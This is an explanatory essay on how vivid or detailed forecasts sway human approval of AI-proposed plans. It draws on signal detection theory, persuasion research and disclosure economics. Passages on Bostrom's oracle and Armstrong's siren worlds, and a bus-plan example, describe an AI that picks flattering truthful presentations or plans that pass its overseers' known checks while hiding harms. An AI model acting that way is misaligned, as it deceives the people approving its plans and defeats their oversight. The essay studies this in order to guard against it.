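# How the Richness of Forecasts Affects Human Approval of AI-Proposed Plans

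## What a rich forecast is and how its effect on approval is measured

Many AI systems now propose a plan, or course of action, and wait for a person to approve, reject or change it. The plan usually comes with a forecast, a statement of what will probably happen if it goes ahead. Coding agents already work this way in the "plan modes" that *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes, and a hospital or a city could do the same. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) notes that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. Approving or rejecting a plan is about the simplest form of such oversight. The forecast can be a line of figures, a story, a chart, a picture or a simulation. The question is whether the form of the forecast changes the person's decision,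 even when every version is true.

In an invented example, an AI system proposes that a city replace its winding bus routes with fewer, straighter ones that run more often. The city's transport officer could receive the forecast as three numbers: the average journey falls from 41 minutes to 36, running costs fall by 2%, and 6% of residents end up more than 500 metres further from a stop. The officer could instead read a story about Amina, a night-shift nurse who no longer waits twenty minutes in the dark for the number 22 and gets home before her son leaves for school. A chart could show the new journey time as a range, most likely 36 minutes but anywhere from 33 to 40. The officer could also put on a headset, stand at the new stop outside the hospital, board the bus and watch the streets go by.

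Suppose all four are faithful to the same model of the city. The three numbers are a sparse summary, a forecast cut down to a few statements. The story, the chart and the simulation are rich forecasts, but "rich" covers several properties that can vary independently. Amount of detail is how many separate facts the forecast contains. Concreteness is whether those facts concern particular people, places and moments or only categories and averages. A forecast has narrative form when it follows someone through events that lead to one another. Visual realism is how closely the pictures resemble what a person would see, and immersion is how far the display surrounds the viewer and shuts out everything else.

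A forecast can be rich in several ways that don't always occur together. A spreadsheet with the predicted wait at each of 900 stops is very detailed, but hardly anyone would find it vivid, meaning emotionally interesting, concrete and close to the senses. One sentence about Amina is concrete and has a plot but contains very few facts. A photograph of the new bus stop is realistic without being immersive. A cartoon city in a headset is immersive and also interactive, since the officer chooses where to look, but it isn't realistic. An experiment on stories is therefore weak evidence about simulations, and an experiment that changes everything at once can't show which change affected approval.

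### Keeping the information constant

A more basic problem with comparing the simulation to the three numbers is that the simulation usually contains more information. The officer in the headset may notice that the new hospital stop has no shelter and turn the plan down for that reason, which may be a good one.

This confound appeared early in research on teaching with animated graphics. *Animation* (Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt, 2002) reviewed studies in which students had learned more from moving diagrams than from still ones, and repeatedly found that the two diagrams differed in content. In a study of the circulatory system, only the animated heart included the pathways of the blood, and in a study of an electronic circuit, only the animation showed how the components responded to each action. The still diagrams could have included this information. In other studies, the students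 with the animation could interact with it or had to predict what would happen next, and both of those help learning by themselves.

In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) calculate how much the extra information is worth to someone who must decide each night whether to salt a car park. The expected low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies from night to night. Leaving the car park unsalted on a freezing night loses 100 points, and salting it when it doesn't freeze loses 10. One display shows only the expected low. The other three also show the spread, as a 95% interval, a shaded gradient or an animation of possible outcomes. A rational viewer who sees only the expected low does best never to salt, and loses about 8 points a night on average. A rational viewer who also sees the spread salts on the more uncertain nights and loses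 about 5.7. Wu and colleagues call this difference the information loss of the poorer display. A rational viewer would do equally well with any of the three displays that show the spread, so if real people do better with one of them, the cause is how they read and use it.

A clean experiment on forecasts would put the same facts into every version of the bus plan's forecast and change only the form, as those three displays do for the weather. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this, with AI models as the reviewers. Five language models judged an assistant's recommendations, for instance of a restaurant that had to meet several criteria. The recommendation and the customer reviews stayed the same, and only the assistant's account of its own checking varied, from no account at all to one that covered every criterion. The models caught almost every error however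 detailed the account was, but some rejected more correct recommendations when it was more detailed. The most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations without an account and 96% with the most detailed ones, while two of the five barely changed. People may react quite differently, and an account of past checking is not a forecast, but these results are a reason not to assume that more detail can only raise approval.

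The control is harder to achieve with human readers, because people infer facts that nobody has stated. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this in surveys about imaginary scenarios. If the survey describes a country as "a democracy", respondents also change their beliefs about where it is, and the researcher can no longer tell which belief affected their answers. A polished bus simulation could similarly lead the officer to conclude that engineers spent months on the plan, or that the money is already available, even though it presents the same facts as a plainer forecast.

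Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which here would mean asking each group of officers how long they think the modelling took. The answers should not differ between formats. Telling respondents to treat the scenario as abstract did not help even out their background beliefs, and spelling out background details helped only for those details and closely related ones. Writing a chance event into the scenario tended to even out background beliefs in general, though it brings problems of its own. For the bus plan, the experimenter could tell every officer that the software picks the format by lottery.

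Whether such inferences count as a confound depends on the question. A city that wants to know what will happen if it buys the simulation software should include them, since its officers will also draw them in practice. But a psychologist who wants to measure the effect of vividness while holding beliefs about the facts constant has to remove them.

### Approval, discrimination and bias

Suppose the experiment is well controlled and the simulation raises the approval rate, the share of proposed plans that people approve. This does not yet show that anyone has made a mistake, because the officers may have been turning down good plans when three numbers gave them no idea of what the plan would be like. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyzes a related case with a formal model of people who take advice from an AI. In the model, a general leaning towards acceptance improves the results when the AI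 is more accurate than the person, but can hurt them when the person is more accurate.

Studies of AI advice often measure reliance, the share of cases in which the person follows the AI's recommendation, right or wrong. Like the approval rate, this doesn't show whether the person decided correctly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) argues that what matters is whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting bad advice is over-reliance and rejecting good advice is under-reliance, and a single agreement rate doesn't show how often each occurs.

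The standard tool for pulling them apart is signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint sounds and sights. Applied to plans, it assumes that each plan makes some impression of quality on the approver. Good plans make a better impression on average, but the impressions overlap, and some bad plans look better than some good ones. The approver says yes to anything above a personal threshold. Approving a good plan is a hit and approving a bad one is a false alarm. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

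d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first measure, d', is discrimination, or how far apart good and bad plans look to the approver. When d' is zero, the approver cannot tell them apart. The second measure, c, is response bias, or where the threshold sits. When c is zero, the approver leans neither way, and when it is negative, the approver leans toward approving.

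In a hypothetical example, an AI system proposes 200 plans, 100 good and 100 bad. One group of approvers gets sparse summaries and a comparable group gets rich forecasts of the same plans.

| | Sparse summaries | Rich forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans approved (of 100) | 70 | 85 |
| Bad plans approved (of 100) | 30 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 67.5% |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 67.5% |
| d' | 1.05 | 1.04 |
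| c | 0 | −0.52 |

With sparse summaries, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.30) is −0.52, which gives a d' of 1.05 and a c of zero. With rich forecasts, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.50) is 0, which gives a d' of 1.04 and a c of −0.52. Approval rises by more than a third because the approvers say yes more easily, but they are no better or worse at telling good plans from bad. They approve 15 more good plans and 20 more bad ones, so the share of correct decisions drops slightly.

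The drop in correct decisions depends on the share of plans that are good, though. If 160 of the 200 plans had been good, the same two groups would have decided correctly on 70% with sparse summaries and 78% with rich forecasts. The groups would be equally accurate if four in every seven plans were good. Whether a lower approval threshold helps or harms also depends on how serious the errors are, because a city can reverse a bad bus route fairly easily but cannot undo the demolition of a bridge.

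Researchers who count only approvals can also miss a real improvement. If people using a third format approved 85 of the good plans and 15 of the bad ones, the approval rate would stay at 50%, the same as for the sparse summaries, but d' would double to about 2.07.

Percent correct is not a safe substitute either. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two imaginary people in a test of memory for faces, one with 84% of answers correct and the other with 74%. Both have a d' of 2.0, but the one with the lower score says "yes, I saw that face" more readily. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty has moved, so measures to restore their ability to see faults would address the wrong problem.

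Thresholds do move when people work with AI. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some without AI and others with various kinds of AI help. Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present, and those who knew more about the task were just as susceptible to the shift. A group that could explore the AI's evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people who worked alone. Judging whether a theme is present differs from approving a plan, and little was at stake. Still, the study shows that an interface can change the kinds of errors people make while their overall accuracy stays about the same.

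The sign of c depends on which response counts as a yes. Chen and colleagues treat the rejection of a faulty recommendation as the hit, so in their results a more negative c means a greater readiness to reject. The formulas assume that impressions of good and bad plans follow normal curves with equal spread. Experimenters need graded ratings to test this assumption, because yes-or-no answers are not enough.

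A fall in c could mean either that approvers have become less demanding or that every plan now looks better to them. If rich forecasts made all 200 plans seem 0.52 standard deviations more attractive and the approvers kept their old standard, the table would be the same. That boost would be presentation appeal, the part of a plan's attractiveness that comes from how it is shown rather than what it will do. If the boost were larger for bad plans, perhaps because an AI system had chosen which honest forecasts to show in order to win approval, d' would also fall.

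### Effect sizes and kinds of evidence

Most experiments on vividness and stories do not report d' or c, because they ask for ratings of attitude or intention and there is often no correct answer. They report an effect size, commonly d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If officers who see the simulation rate the bus plan at 60 out of 100 on average, officers who see the numbers rate it at 50, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20, then d is 0.5. Both d and d' are expressed in standard deviations, but d measures the difference in ratings between two formats, while d' measures how well people tell good plans from bad ones. A d of 0.5 in favour of the simulation measures how much more people liked the plan, but the simulation could have raised their ratings of bad plans by just as much.

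Evidence on rich forecasts comes from theory, laboratory experiments, field experiments and usage records. Theory can show that a true forecast could mislead a sensible approver under stated assumptions, but not how often that happens or how much it matters. A laboratory experiment can establish cause because random assignment, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, lets researchers read a difference between groups as an effect of the treatment plus some noise. The experimenter can also decide in advance which plans are good, and so measure discrimination. The drawback is artificiality: of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. A field experiment randomises the forecast format for people whose decisions have consequences. It gives a believable estimate of the effect on the approval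 rate, but usually a poor measure of discrimination, since no one finds out how the rejected plans would have turned out. Usage records from deployed systems cover far more decisions than any experiment and show what people do in ordinary work. But the formats weren't assigned at random, so if plans with long, detailed forecasts win more approvals, they may simply have been better plans, easier ones, or plans for users who approve nearly everything.

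## Theory: why true forecasts can still mislead the person who approves

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an early version of the bus officer's situation, with far higher stakes. Bostrom uses "genie" for an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A "genie-with-a-preview" would first predict the important results and ask the user to confirm the command.

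Later in the book, the preview covers the entire future. Before switching on an AI that will act without further orders, its operators ask an "oracle" (an AI that only answers questions) what that AI would do. The oracle might show pictures of the future, along with statistics on how many sentient beings there will be and how well off they will be. It might also give intimate biographies of a few randomly chosen people and point out things the operators hadn't thought to ask about.

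Such a preview could expose a disastrous mistake in time, but Bostrom also sees drawbacks. Factions that had agreed to a fair procedure might back out once they saw what it would give them. A sponsor committed to the morally best outcome might lose heart on seeing the sacrifices it required. A reviewer who could send back draft after draft might keep changing the future until it suited present tastes. Bostrom still favours the preview, but would give the reviewer only a simple veto, which could be used a few times before the whole project ended.

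All of this assumes that the oracle is reliable. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom considers an oracle that nobody can trust and gives nearly the opposite advice about detail. He says people should ask it few questions and avoid taking in too much of the answers, because a plausible message could be subtly manipulative. If the oracle finds a flaw in a design, it should explain the flaw in at most twenty words. The pictures and biographies that are useful when a forecaster is reliable are therefore dangerous when it isn't, and the approver may not know whether it is.

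Even an honest AI that is trying to help can give a preview that leaves out what matters to the person. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, explains why. The future is too big to show in full, so the AI has to summarise it and direct the person's attention to whatever they would object to. It can do this only if it already suspects the objection. Suppose the old number 22 stops at a cemetery that a few elderly people visit every week. If the officer cares about this more than the AI realises, they could tour the simulated network for an hour and never come across it.

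### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that has hidden its terrible aims. Its operators have confined it so that it can only design future worlds and show them to people, along with the steps that would bring each one about. If the people approve a world, it comes about exactly as shown. The confinement works, so the AI can't misrepresent anything and is free only to choose which worlds to present.

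Armstrong argues that this is enough, because the inspection is much simpler than the world being inspected. What he calls the inspection criteria include the inspectors' values, their habits of following up first impressions, the measures they use to summarise what they see, and any clever tricks for finding out what is really going on. However good these criteria are, they cover only a small part of a future. The AI can therefore look for what Armstrong calls a siren world, which passes every check the inspectors will make and is as bad as possible everywhere else.

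Examining a forecast for longer may not help. Armstrong imagines a siren world that seems complicated and wrong at first, but hints at something worth following up. Each discovery then confirms something the inspector already half believed about the good life. Even doubts turn into confirmations, and after a while the inspector seems to understand goodness better than before. A simulation that people can explore for days might have this effect, but it's hard to see how a forecast of three numbers could.

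A bus plan could contain a much milder version. Suppose the officer always checks the hospital stop, the morning rush and the fares. An AI system that knew this and had different aims from the city's could search thousands of route maps for one that does well on all three but leaves the eastern suburbs without an evening service. The simulation would accurately show the missing buses to anyone who looked at those suburbs in the evening.

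Even without a malicious AI, a search for the world that scores best on the inspection criteria has a similar problem, because it selects for seeming good. Armstrong calls the result a marketing world, and anything bad about it is a side effect of the effort that went into appearances. He imagines two superintelligences competing to impress an outside observer. One looks after independent, happy people, while the other controls puppets and can make them do anything and appear to feel anything. The puppets will probably score higher, since people who are really happy don't spend their time demonstrating it to observers.

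A sparse summary does not avoid this problem. If a search filters worlds by a summary score, then by automated checks and finally by a short human inspection, it will select whichever world best passes all three filters. A summary of three numbers gives the search less to optimize than a simulation does, but it also shows the inspector less of the plan.

Armstrong proposes searching less hard, for example by satisficing, which means accepting something good enough instead of looking for the best. The inspectors would decide what counts as a really good world and pick at random among those that qualify. Armstrong thinks siren and marketing worlds are rare and get chosen only because they score so high, so a random pick would usually miss them. A commenter suggested taking the first acceptable world, which Armstrong thought was even better.

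The other way is to search fewer options. Armstrong illustrates this with astronomically small fractions, but larger ones show the same effect. Suppose one plan in 100 is really good, and one in a million is a trap that outscores all the good ones. A search of 10 plans has only about a 10% chance of including a good plan. A search of 1,000 will almost certainly include one, with a 0.1% chance of also including a trap. A search of 10 million will almost certainly include a trap, which will then score highest.

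One commenter on the post objected that accepting the first good-looking world is no protection if a malicious AI chooses which worlds to show, and Armstrong agreed that it might even make things worse. Another questioned whether the traps are rare. An AI whose values are almost right could produce a world that looks excellent but isn't, and such AIs may be easier to build than ones with the right values, so a random pick among good-looking worlds could easily be a bad one.

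Another objection applies specifically to realistic previews. Suppose the inspectors look at an image of a random spot in the predicted future. A dangerous AI in that future would have a reason to cover the Earth with billboards arguing for building it. An inspector might read one and be persuaded to build the AI, whatever decision the preview was supposed to inform.

A commenter doubted that anyone could search through whole universes. Armstrong replied that people may well ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result and then approve or reject it. He said the siren problem arises in that case too. This kind of review is much closer to what a bus officer or a programmer does.

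The most important objection for ordinary plans came from commenters who agreed that the best-looking world is unlikely to be the best one, but saw no reason to expect it to be worse than a random world that also looks good. If how good a world looks is any guide to how good it is, the best-looking world should still be a better choice than most.

### A model of choosing the best-looking plan

A simple statistical model helps to settle when the commenters are right. Let each plan have an apparent value A, which is how good it seems to the approver:

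A = V + B + E

V is the plan's true value, B is the appeal of its presentation, and E is the error from missing information, since an officer given only three numbers has to guess the rest. B and E can both arise even when every statement in the forecast is true. Suppose V, B and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The AI system generates n plans, and the one that looks best is chosen.

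The winner will look worth m(n) × sd(A) on average, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal curve and sd is the standard deviation. Only part of that is real. On average the real part is the share of the variance in A that comes from V, or var(V)/var(A). Multiplying the two gives:

expected true value of the chosen plan = m(n) × var(V) / sd(A)

For 100 plans, m(n) is about 2.51. With var(V) set to 1, the formulas give these results:

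| Forecast | sd(B) | sd(E) | Chosen plan looks worth | Chosen plan is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, no appeal | 0 | 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Complete, some appeal | 0.5 | 0 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| Complete, strong appeal | 1 | 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Sparse summary | 0 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Rich, some appeal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.07 | 2.05 |
| Rich, strong appeal | 1 | 0.5 | 3.76 | 1.67 |

Here, presentation appeal leads the approver to a worse plan and makes that plan look better than the best plan would have looked without it. An approver who knows the variances can correct for the inflated score. With sd(B) at 1 and no missing information, a plan's expected value is half its apparent value, so the approver should expect 1.77 from a plan that scores 3.55. That correction would prevent a bad approval if the plan had to be worth at least 2 to justify the disruption. But halving every plan's score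 still leaves the same plan ranked first.

B and E have the same effect in the model, so strong appeal and a sparse summary produce the same numbers. A rich forecast therefore improves the choice when it removes more variance from E than it adds to B. In the table, replacing the sparse summary with a rich forecast cuts sd(E) from 1 to 0.5, which removes 0.75 of variance, so the rich forecast is better as long as sd(B) stays below about 0.87. If the approver were unaffected by presentation appeal and interpreted everything correctly, extra information could never make the choice worse on average, because the approver could always ignore it. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s.

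B affects the choice among plans only to the extent that it varies between them. A simulation that made every plan look better by the same amount would raise the approval rate but leave the ranking unchanged.

In this model the commenters are right, because a wider search always finds a better plan, even though the overestimate also grows. With sd(B) at 1 and no missing information, the chosen plan is worth 1.09 on average when the AI system compares 10 plans, 1.77 when it compares 100 and 2.29 when it compares 1,000. Armstrong's warning depends on something that the model leaves out.

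One possibility is that B has heavy tails, meaning that very extreme values are uncommon but much less rare than on a normal curve. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 has an appeal of 10 and the rest have none. The best-looking of 100 plans is then worth about 2.27 on average, but the best-looking of 1,000 is worth only about 1.37, because a wider search is much more likely to include one of the appealing plans. If wider searches keep finding plans with even more extreme appeal, the expected value of the best-looking plan falls towards that of a plan picked at random.

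The winner can be worse than a random plan only if V and B are negatively correlated. Armstrong answered the objection by arguing that they are, because resources are finite and effort spent making a plan look good can't also go into making it good. Similarly, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. When V and B are correlated, the numerator in the formula becomes var(V) + cov(V,B). If sd(B) is 2, the correlation is −0.8 and no information is missing, the best-looking of 100 plans looks worth 3.36 but is worth −1.12.

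Real plans may not involve such a strong trade-off. A commenter argued that good things tend to come together, as when an engineer who optimises a car for speed and fuel efficiency ends up with an aerodynamic shape without asking for it. Armstrong replied that even if a world can be high on two qualities, the world that is highest on one may not be high on the other. Another commenter proposed testing this by giving the AI only half of the requirements and counting how often its plans also meet the other half. A city could try this with bus plans fairly cheaply.

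The model also assumes that B is random, but an AI system that favours one plan can choose how to present it. Suppose there are 20 truthful ways to present each plan, and their appeal varies with a standard deviation of 1. The most flattering of the 20 adds about 1.87 on average. If the AI system chooses the most flattering presentation for its favourite and presents the rest at random, an average plan can compete with plans that are nearly two standard deviations better. This is selective truth, advice in which every statement is true but the choice of statements misleads.

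The model also suggests that Bostrom's rule of allowing only a few vetoes doesn't help much unless the AI system's own search is also limited, or aims at something other than approval. A reviewer with three vetoes sees at most four plans. But if the AI system picked those four from a million plans because the reviewer was most likely to approve them, the search still covered a million plans.

### Advisers with their own aims

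Economists have studied a related problem in which both sides reason correctly, so the appeal of the presentation has no effect and only the adviser's choice of what to tell matters. The most encouraging result comes from Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). A seller knows how good a product is and can prove it or keep quiet, but can't lie. Milgrom showed that the buyer still learns the truth.

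Suppose each bus plan has a quality score from 1 to 10, with all scores equally likely. The AI system has the score and can prove it, and discloses it only when doing so raises the officer's estimate of the plan. If the system never disclosed scores, the officer would assume the average, 5.5. Disclosing any score of 6 or more would then raise the estimate, so the system would disclose those, and silence would imply a score from 1 to 5, which averages 3. The system would then disclose a 4 or a 5 as well, and silence would imply a score from 1 to 3. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until silence can only mean a 1.

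Selective truth would be harmless if unravelling worked for every forecast, because the officer would read each omission as bad news. Unravelling requires that the officer can verify what the AI system discloses, that disclosure imposes almost no burden, and that the officer knows which way the AI system leans. The officer also has to know that the AI system has the information. Suppose that in half of all cases it never calculated the score. A missing score may then be innocent, and the officer rationally values a plan without a disclosed score at about 4.6. Disclosure still helps plans that score 5 or more, but the AI system can withhold scores from 1 to 4 because the officer can't distinguish those plans from the ones that were never scored.

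The officer must also notice that something is missing, which may be harder with a rich forecast than with a sparse one. If the AI system usually reports three numbers and today reports two, the gap is obvious. A simulation with thousands of details looks complete, and the officer may not think to ask about snow. Experimenters have directly tested whether people allow for what an adviser withholds, even in simple cases.

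Much of a forecast can't be verified before the decision. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed unverifiable advice, known as cheap talk, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the standard version, the adviser knows a number ω, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision-maker wants to choose an action equal to ω, and the adviser wants the action to be ω + b, where b measures how far their interests differ. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and their ideal one.

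Let ω be the share of the bus budget that ought to go to the new network, and suppose the AI system's target is 12 percentage points higher, so b is 0.12. If the officer believed exact figures, the AI system would add 12 points to each, and the officer would learn not to believe them. Vaguer messages can still be credible. The AI system can report honestly whether ω is below or above 0.26, and the officer then spends 13% or 63%, the midpoints of the two ranges. When ω is exactly 0.26, the AI system's target is 38%, which is equally far from 13% and 63%. The target is closer to 13% when ω is lower and closer to 63% when ω is higher, so the AI system never gains by sending the wrong message.

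More generally, the adviser can credibly say only which of several intervals ω falls in. Each interval is 4b longer than the one before, and the largest possible number of intervals is:

N = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number

This gives 7 intervals when b is 0.01, 4 when it is 0.04, 3 when it is 0.08 and 2 when it is 0.12. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the form of the message makes no difference. If the officer can't check the details, a rational officer would learn the same thing from "above 0.26" whether the AI system presents it as a sentence, a story about Amina or a headset tour.

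Actual AI systems don't play this game the way the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the adviser's role, told them ω and b, and collected 39,569 messages. The models mostly stated the true number plus b instead of being vague. At b = 0.12 their messages carried about four and a half times as much information as the equilibrium allows, and telling them to maximise their own payoff changed little. This exaggeration is harmless to someone who knows b and can subtract it, but an officer who took the figures at face value would overspend by b. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, so they were capable of strategic vagueness.

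An adviser can do better for itself by committing in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this case. Suppose 20 of every 100 bus plans are good, and an officer approves any plan that is at least 50% likely to be good. The officer would approve nothing without a forecast, and only the 20 good plans with full information. Suppose a vendor who profits from every approval sells the city software that simulates only a dry weekday in term time, and says so openly. All 20 good plans run smoothly in that simulation, and so do the 20 bad plans that fail only in snow or at weekends.

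Every simulation is accurate, and the officer knows exactly how the software works. A smooth run means that the plan has an even chance of being good, which just meets the officer's standard, so the officer approves 40 plans, twice as many as full information would justify. The officer decides correctly in 80 of the 100 cases, the same number as someone who rejected every plan unseen. Interpreting the runs rationally does limit the damage. If the officer took any smooth run as proof of a good plan, the vendor could simulate an even easier day, on which nothing goes wrong, and win approval for all 100.

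Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk describes AI advisers better than Bayesian persuasion does, because a language model gives its advice after seeing the facts and can't commit to a disclosure rule that outsiders can verify. That seems right for a chatbot answering a single question. A vendor who builds a fixed forecast format into its software comes much closer to that kind of commitment, and a city that buys the software would do well to choose the simulated days itself.

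## Experiments on vivid wording and on stories against statistics

The officers in the economic models are unaffected by the form of a message. Psychologists have long doubted that this is true of real people. In *Human Inference* (1980), Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid, concrete information influences people more than pallid, abstract information does. *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (Smith and Shaffer, 2000) lists Nisbett and Ross's reasons: people may pay more attention to vivid material, think about it more, go over it more often and remember it more easily. If so, Amina's wait in the dark could sway the bus officer more than a 2% saving in running costs, even if the saving did more good.

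### The dispute over vividness

The early experiments gave this theory little support. In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and called the effect "weak if existent at all". They partly blamed the many loose ways researchers had made messages vivid. Some had compared a recording with a printed text, which differ in much more than vividness.

Six years later, Collins and colleagues suggested that the effect might be an illusion. In their two experiments, as described in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016), people judged vivid messages to be more persuasive, but those messages didn't change their attitudes any more than less vivid ones did. If this is right, a city can't find out which forecast format sways its officers by asking them which one they find most convincing.

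Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments from 27 articles, with 7,575 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned participants to receive a vivid or a plain message. The vivid version might have a photograph instead of a scientific diagram, a personal testimonial instead of neutral information, or concrete words instead of abstract ones. On average, vividness shifted attitudes by d = 0.31 and intentions by d = 0.39 in the direction the message advocated.

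Suppose officers approve half of all plans when they read sparse summaries, and vivid forecasts improve their impression of every plan by 0.31 standard deviations. Approval would then rise from 50% to about 62%. That would be a large change for a city, but there are several reasons to think 0.31 is too high.

One reason is that a few extreme results raise the average a lot. Without them, the effects fall to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. Blondé and Girandola describe the findings as unchanged because both effects are still statistically significant, but the effects are little more than half as large. With a shift of 0.17, approval in the example would rise only to about 57%.

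Blondé and Girandola also left 30 of the 57 eligible articles out of their meta-analysis because they couldn't get the full text or the figures they needed. They also excluded non-significant results reported without means and standard deviations, most of which would presumably have pulled the average towards zero.

Publication bias is also a concern, because journals may be more willing to publish a small experiment if it finds a large effect. Blondé and Girandola plotted effect sizes against precision, and the plot was lopsided in the way such bias would produce. They tested for this asymmetry, got p = 0.07 for attitudes and p = 0.09 for intentions, and concluded that bias was unlikely. But both results were close to the usual cut-off, and these tests often miss real bias when there are only a few dozen experiments. The true average for attitudes is probably nearer 0.2 than 0.3.

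Even a perfect average would be a poor guide to any particular forecast. The effects on attitudes ranged from −0.46 to 1.82, and Blondé and Girandola estimate that about three-quarters of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. They looked for what might explain it:

- Vividness had larger effects in experiments where people remembered more of the message. This comparison used only eight experiments for attitudes and four for intentions.
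- It changed attitudes more where people had more positive thoughts about the message (six experiments), and where the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, rather than negative, such as a health threat (26 experiments).
- Testimonials had larger effects on intentions than other kinds of vividness, and concrete wording had smaller ones.

Nobody randomised these features across experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain the results. But the result for positive topics fits an older theory. In *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (1984), Kisielius and Sternthal proposed that vividness can help or harm a message, depending on how favourable the information available to people is when they form a judgement, and their experiments supported this. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986), they used the same idea to explain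 why so many experiments had found no effect of vividness.

Under this theory, the choice of what to show vividly would matter a lot. A scene of Amina getting home early should help the bus plan, while a scene of an elderly man walking an extra 500 metres in the rain should hurt it. If an AI system showed benefits and harms equally vividly, the officer might give both more weight and might then find it easier to tell good plans from bad ones. If it showed only the benefits vividly, every plan would look better.

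### Attention, memory and distraction

Taylor and Thompson had suggested that vivid messages have an advantage only when other things compete for people's attention. Laboratory experiments rarely create that situation, because participants usually get one message and know they are supposed to attend to it. In 1993, Frey and Eagly tested the idea by playing recorded messages to people who were either told to pay attention or left free to attend to whatever they liked. To their surprise, the vivid message was less persuasive than the plain one among the people who were free to ignore it, and a second experiment gave the same result. Frey and Eagly suspected that the vivid imagery had distracted listeners from the arguments. An officer who has to review thirty plans in a morning may be more like these listeners than like someone told to concentrate on one message.

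The evidence is mixed on whether vividness affects judgment through memory. Blondé and Girandola cite a 1980 experiment by Reyes, Thompson and Bower in which vividness affected later judgments but not immediate ones, as one would expect if it did. But in a 1986 study by Shedler and Manis, photographs made arguments easier to recall and also changed people's judgments, and a statistical analysis suggested that the easier recall did not cause the change in judgment. Thinking about the message (elaboration) may also matter. McGill and Anand found in 1989 that vividness had an effect only when they told people to think carefully about the vivid information.

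Smith and Shaffer tried to reconcile these results by asking whether the images fit the argument. Fitting images should bring relevant ideas to mind and help people follow the message, while unfitting ones should distract from the argument. In their first experiment, 45 students read a message about the health risks of smoking, drinking and overeating. The plain version stated that alcohol slows reactions and makes accidents more likely. One vivid version mentioned "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and the other described reactions slowing "to a snail's pace". Readers of the version with fitting images later recalled 6.5 arguments on average, compared with 4.2 for readers of the other two versions.

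The second experiment comes closer than most of this research to measuring discrimination. Smith and Shaffer gave 288 students a message arguing that airlines should not publicise every terrorist threat. Half of the students got strong arguments and half got weak ones, such as the claim that panicking passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. The students then rated the proposal from 1 to 9. A bigger gap between the ratings after strong and weak arguments means that argument quality mattered more. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation within groups gives a rough counterpart of d'.

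| Version of the message | Rating after weak arguments | Rating after strong arguments | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 | 1.2 |
| Vivid, images don't fit | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 | 0.6 |
| Vivid, images fit | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 | 1.8 |

The weak and strong ratings average about 4.7 both for the plain version and for the one with unfitting images. An experimenter who compared only these averages would have concluded that the unfitting images made no difference, even though the gap between the weak and strong ratings was only about half as large with them.

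The results are less certain than they appear in the table. Among all 288 students, only the difference between the two vivid versions was statistically significant. Among students who said they didn't much enjoy effortful thinking, both vivid versions differed significantly from the plain one, in opposite directions. Students who did enjoy it distinguished strong arguments from weak ones about equally well regardless of the images. However, the difference between the two groups of students fell short of significance.

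The images in the two versions differed in content as well as in fit. The fitting version described a "zit-faced Bozo" making prank calls, which implies that most threats are harmless. The unfitting version used Frey and Eagly's phrase "these foaming martyrs", which implies that the danger is real.

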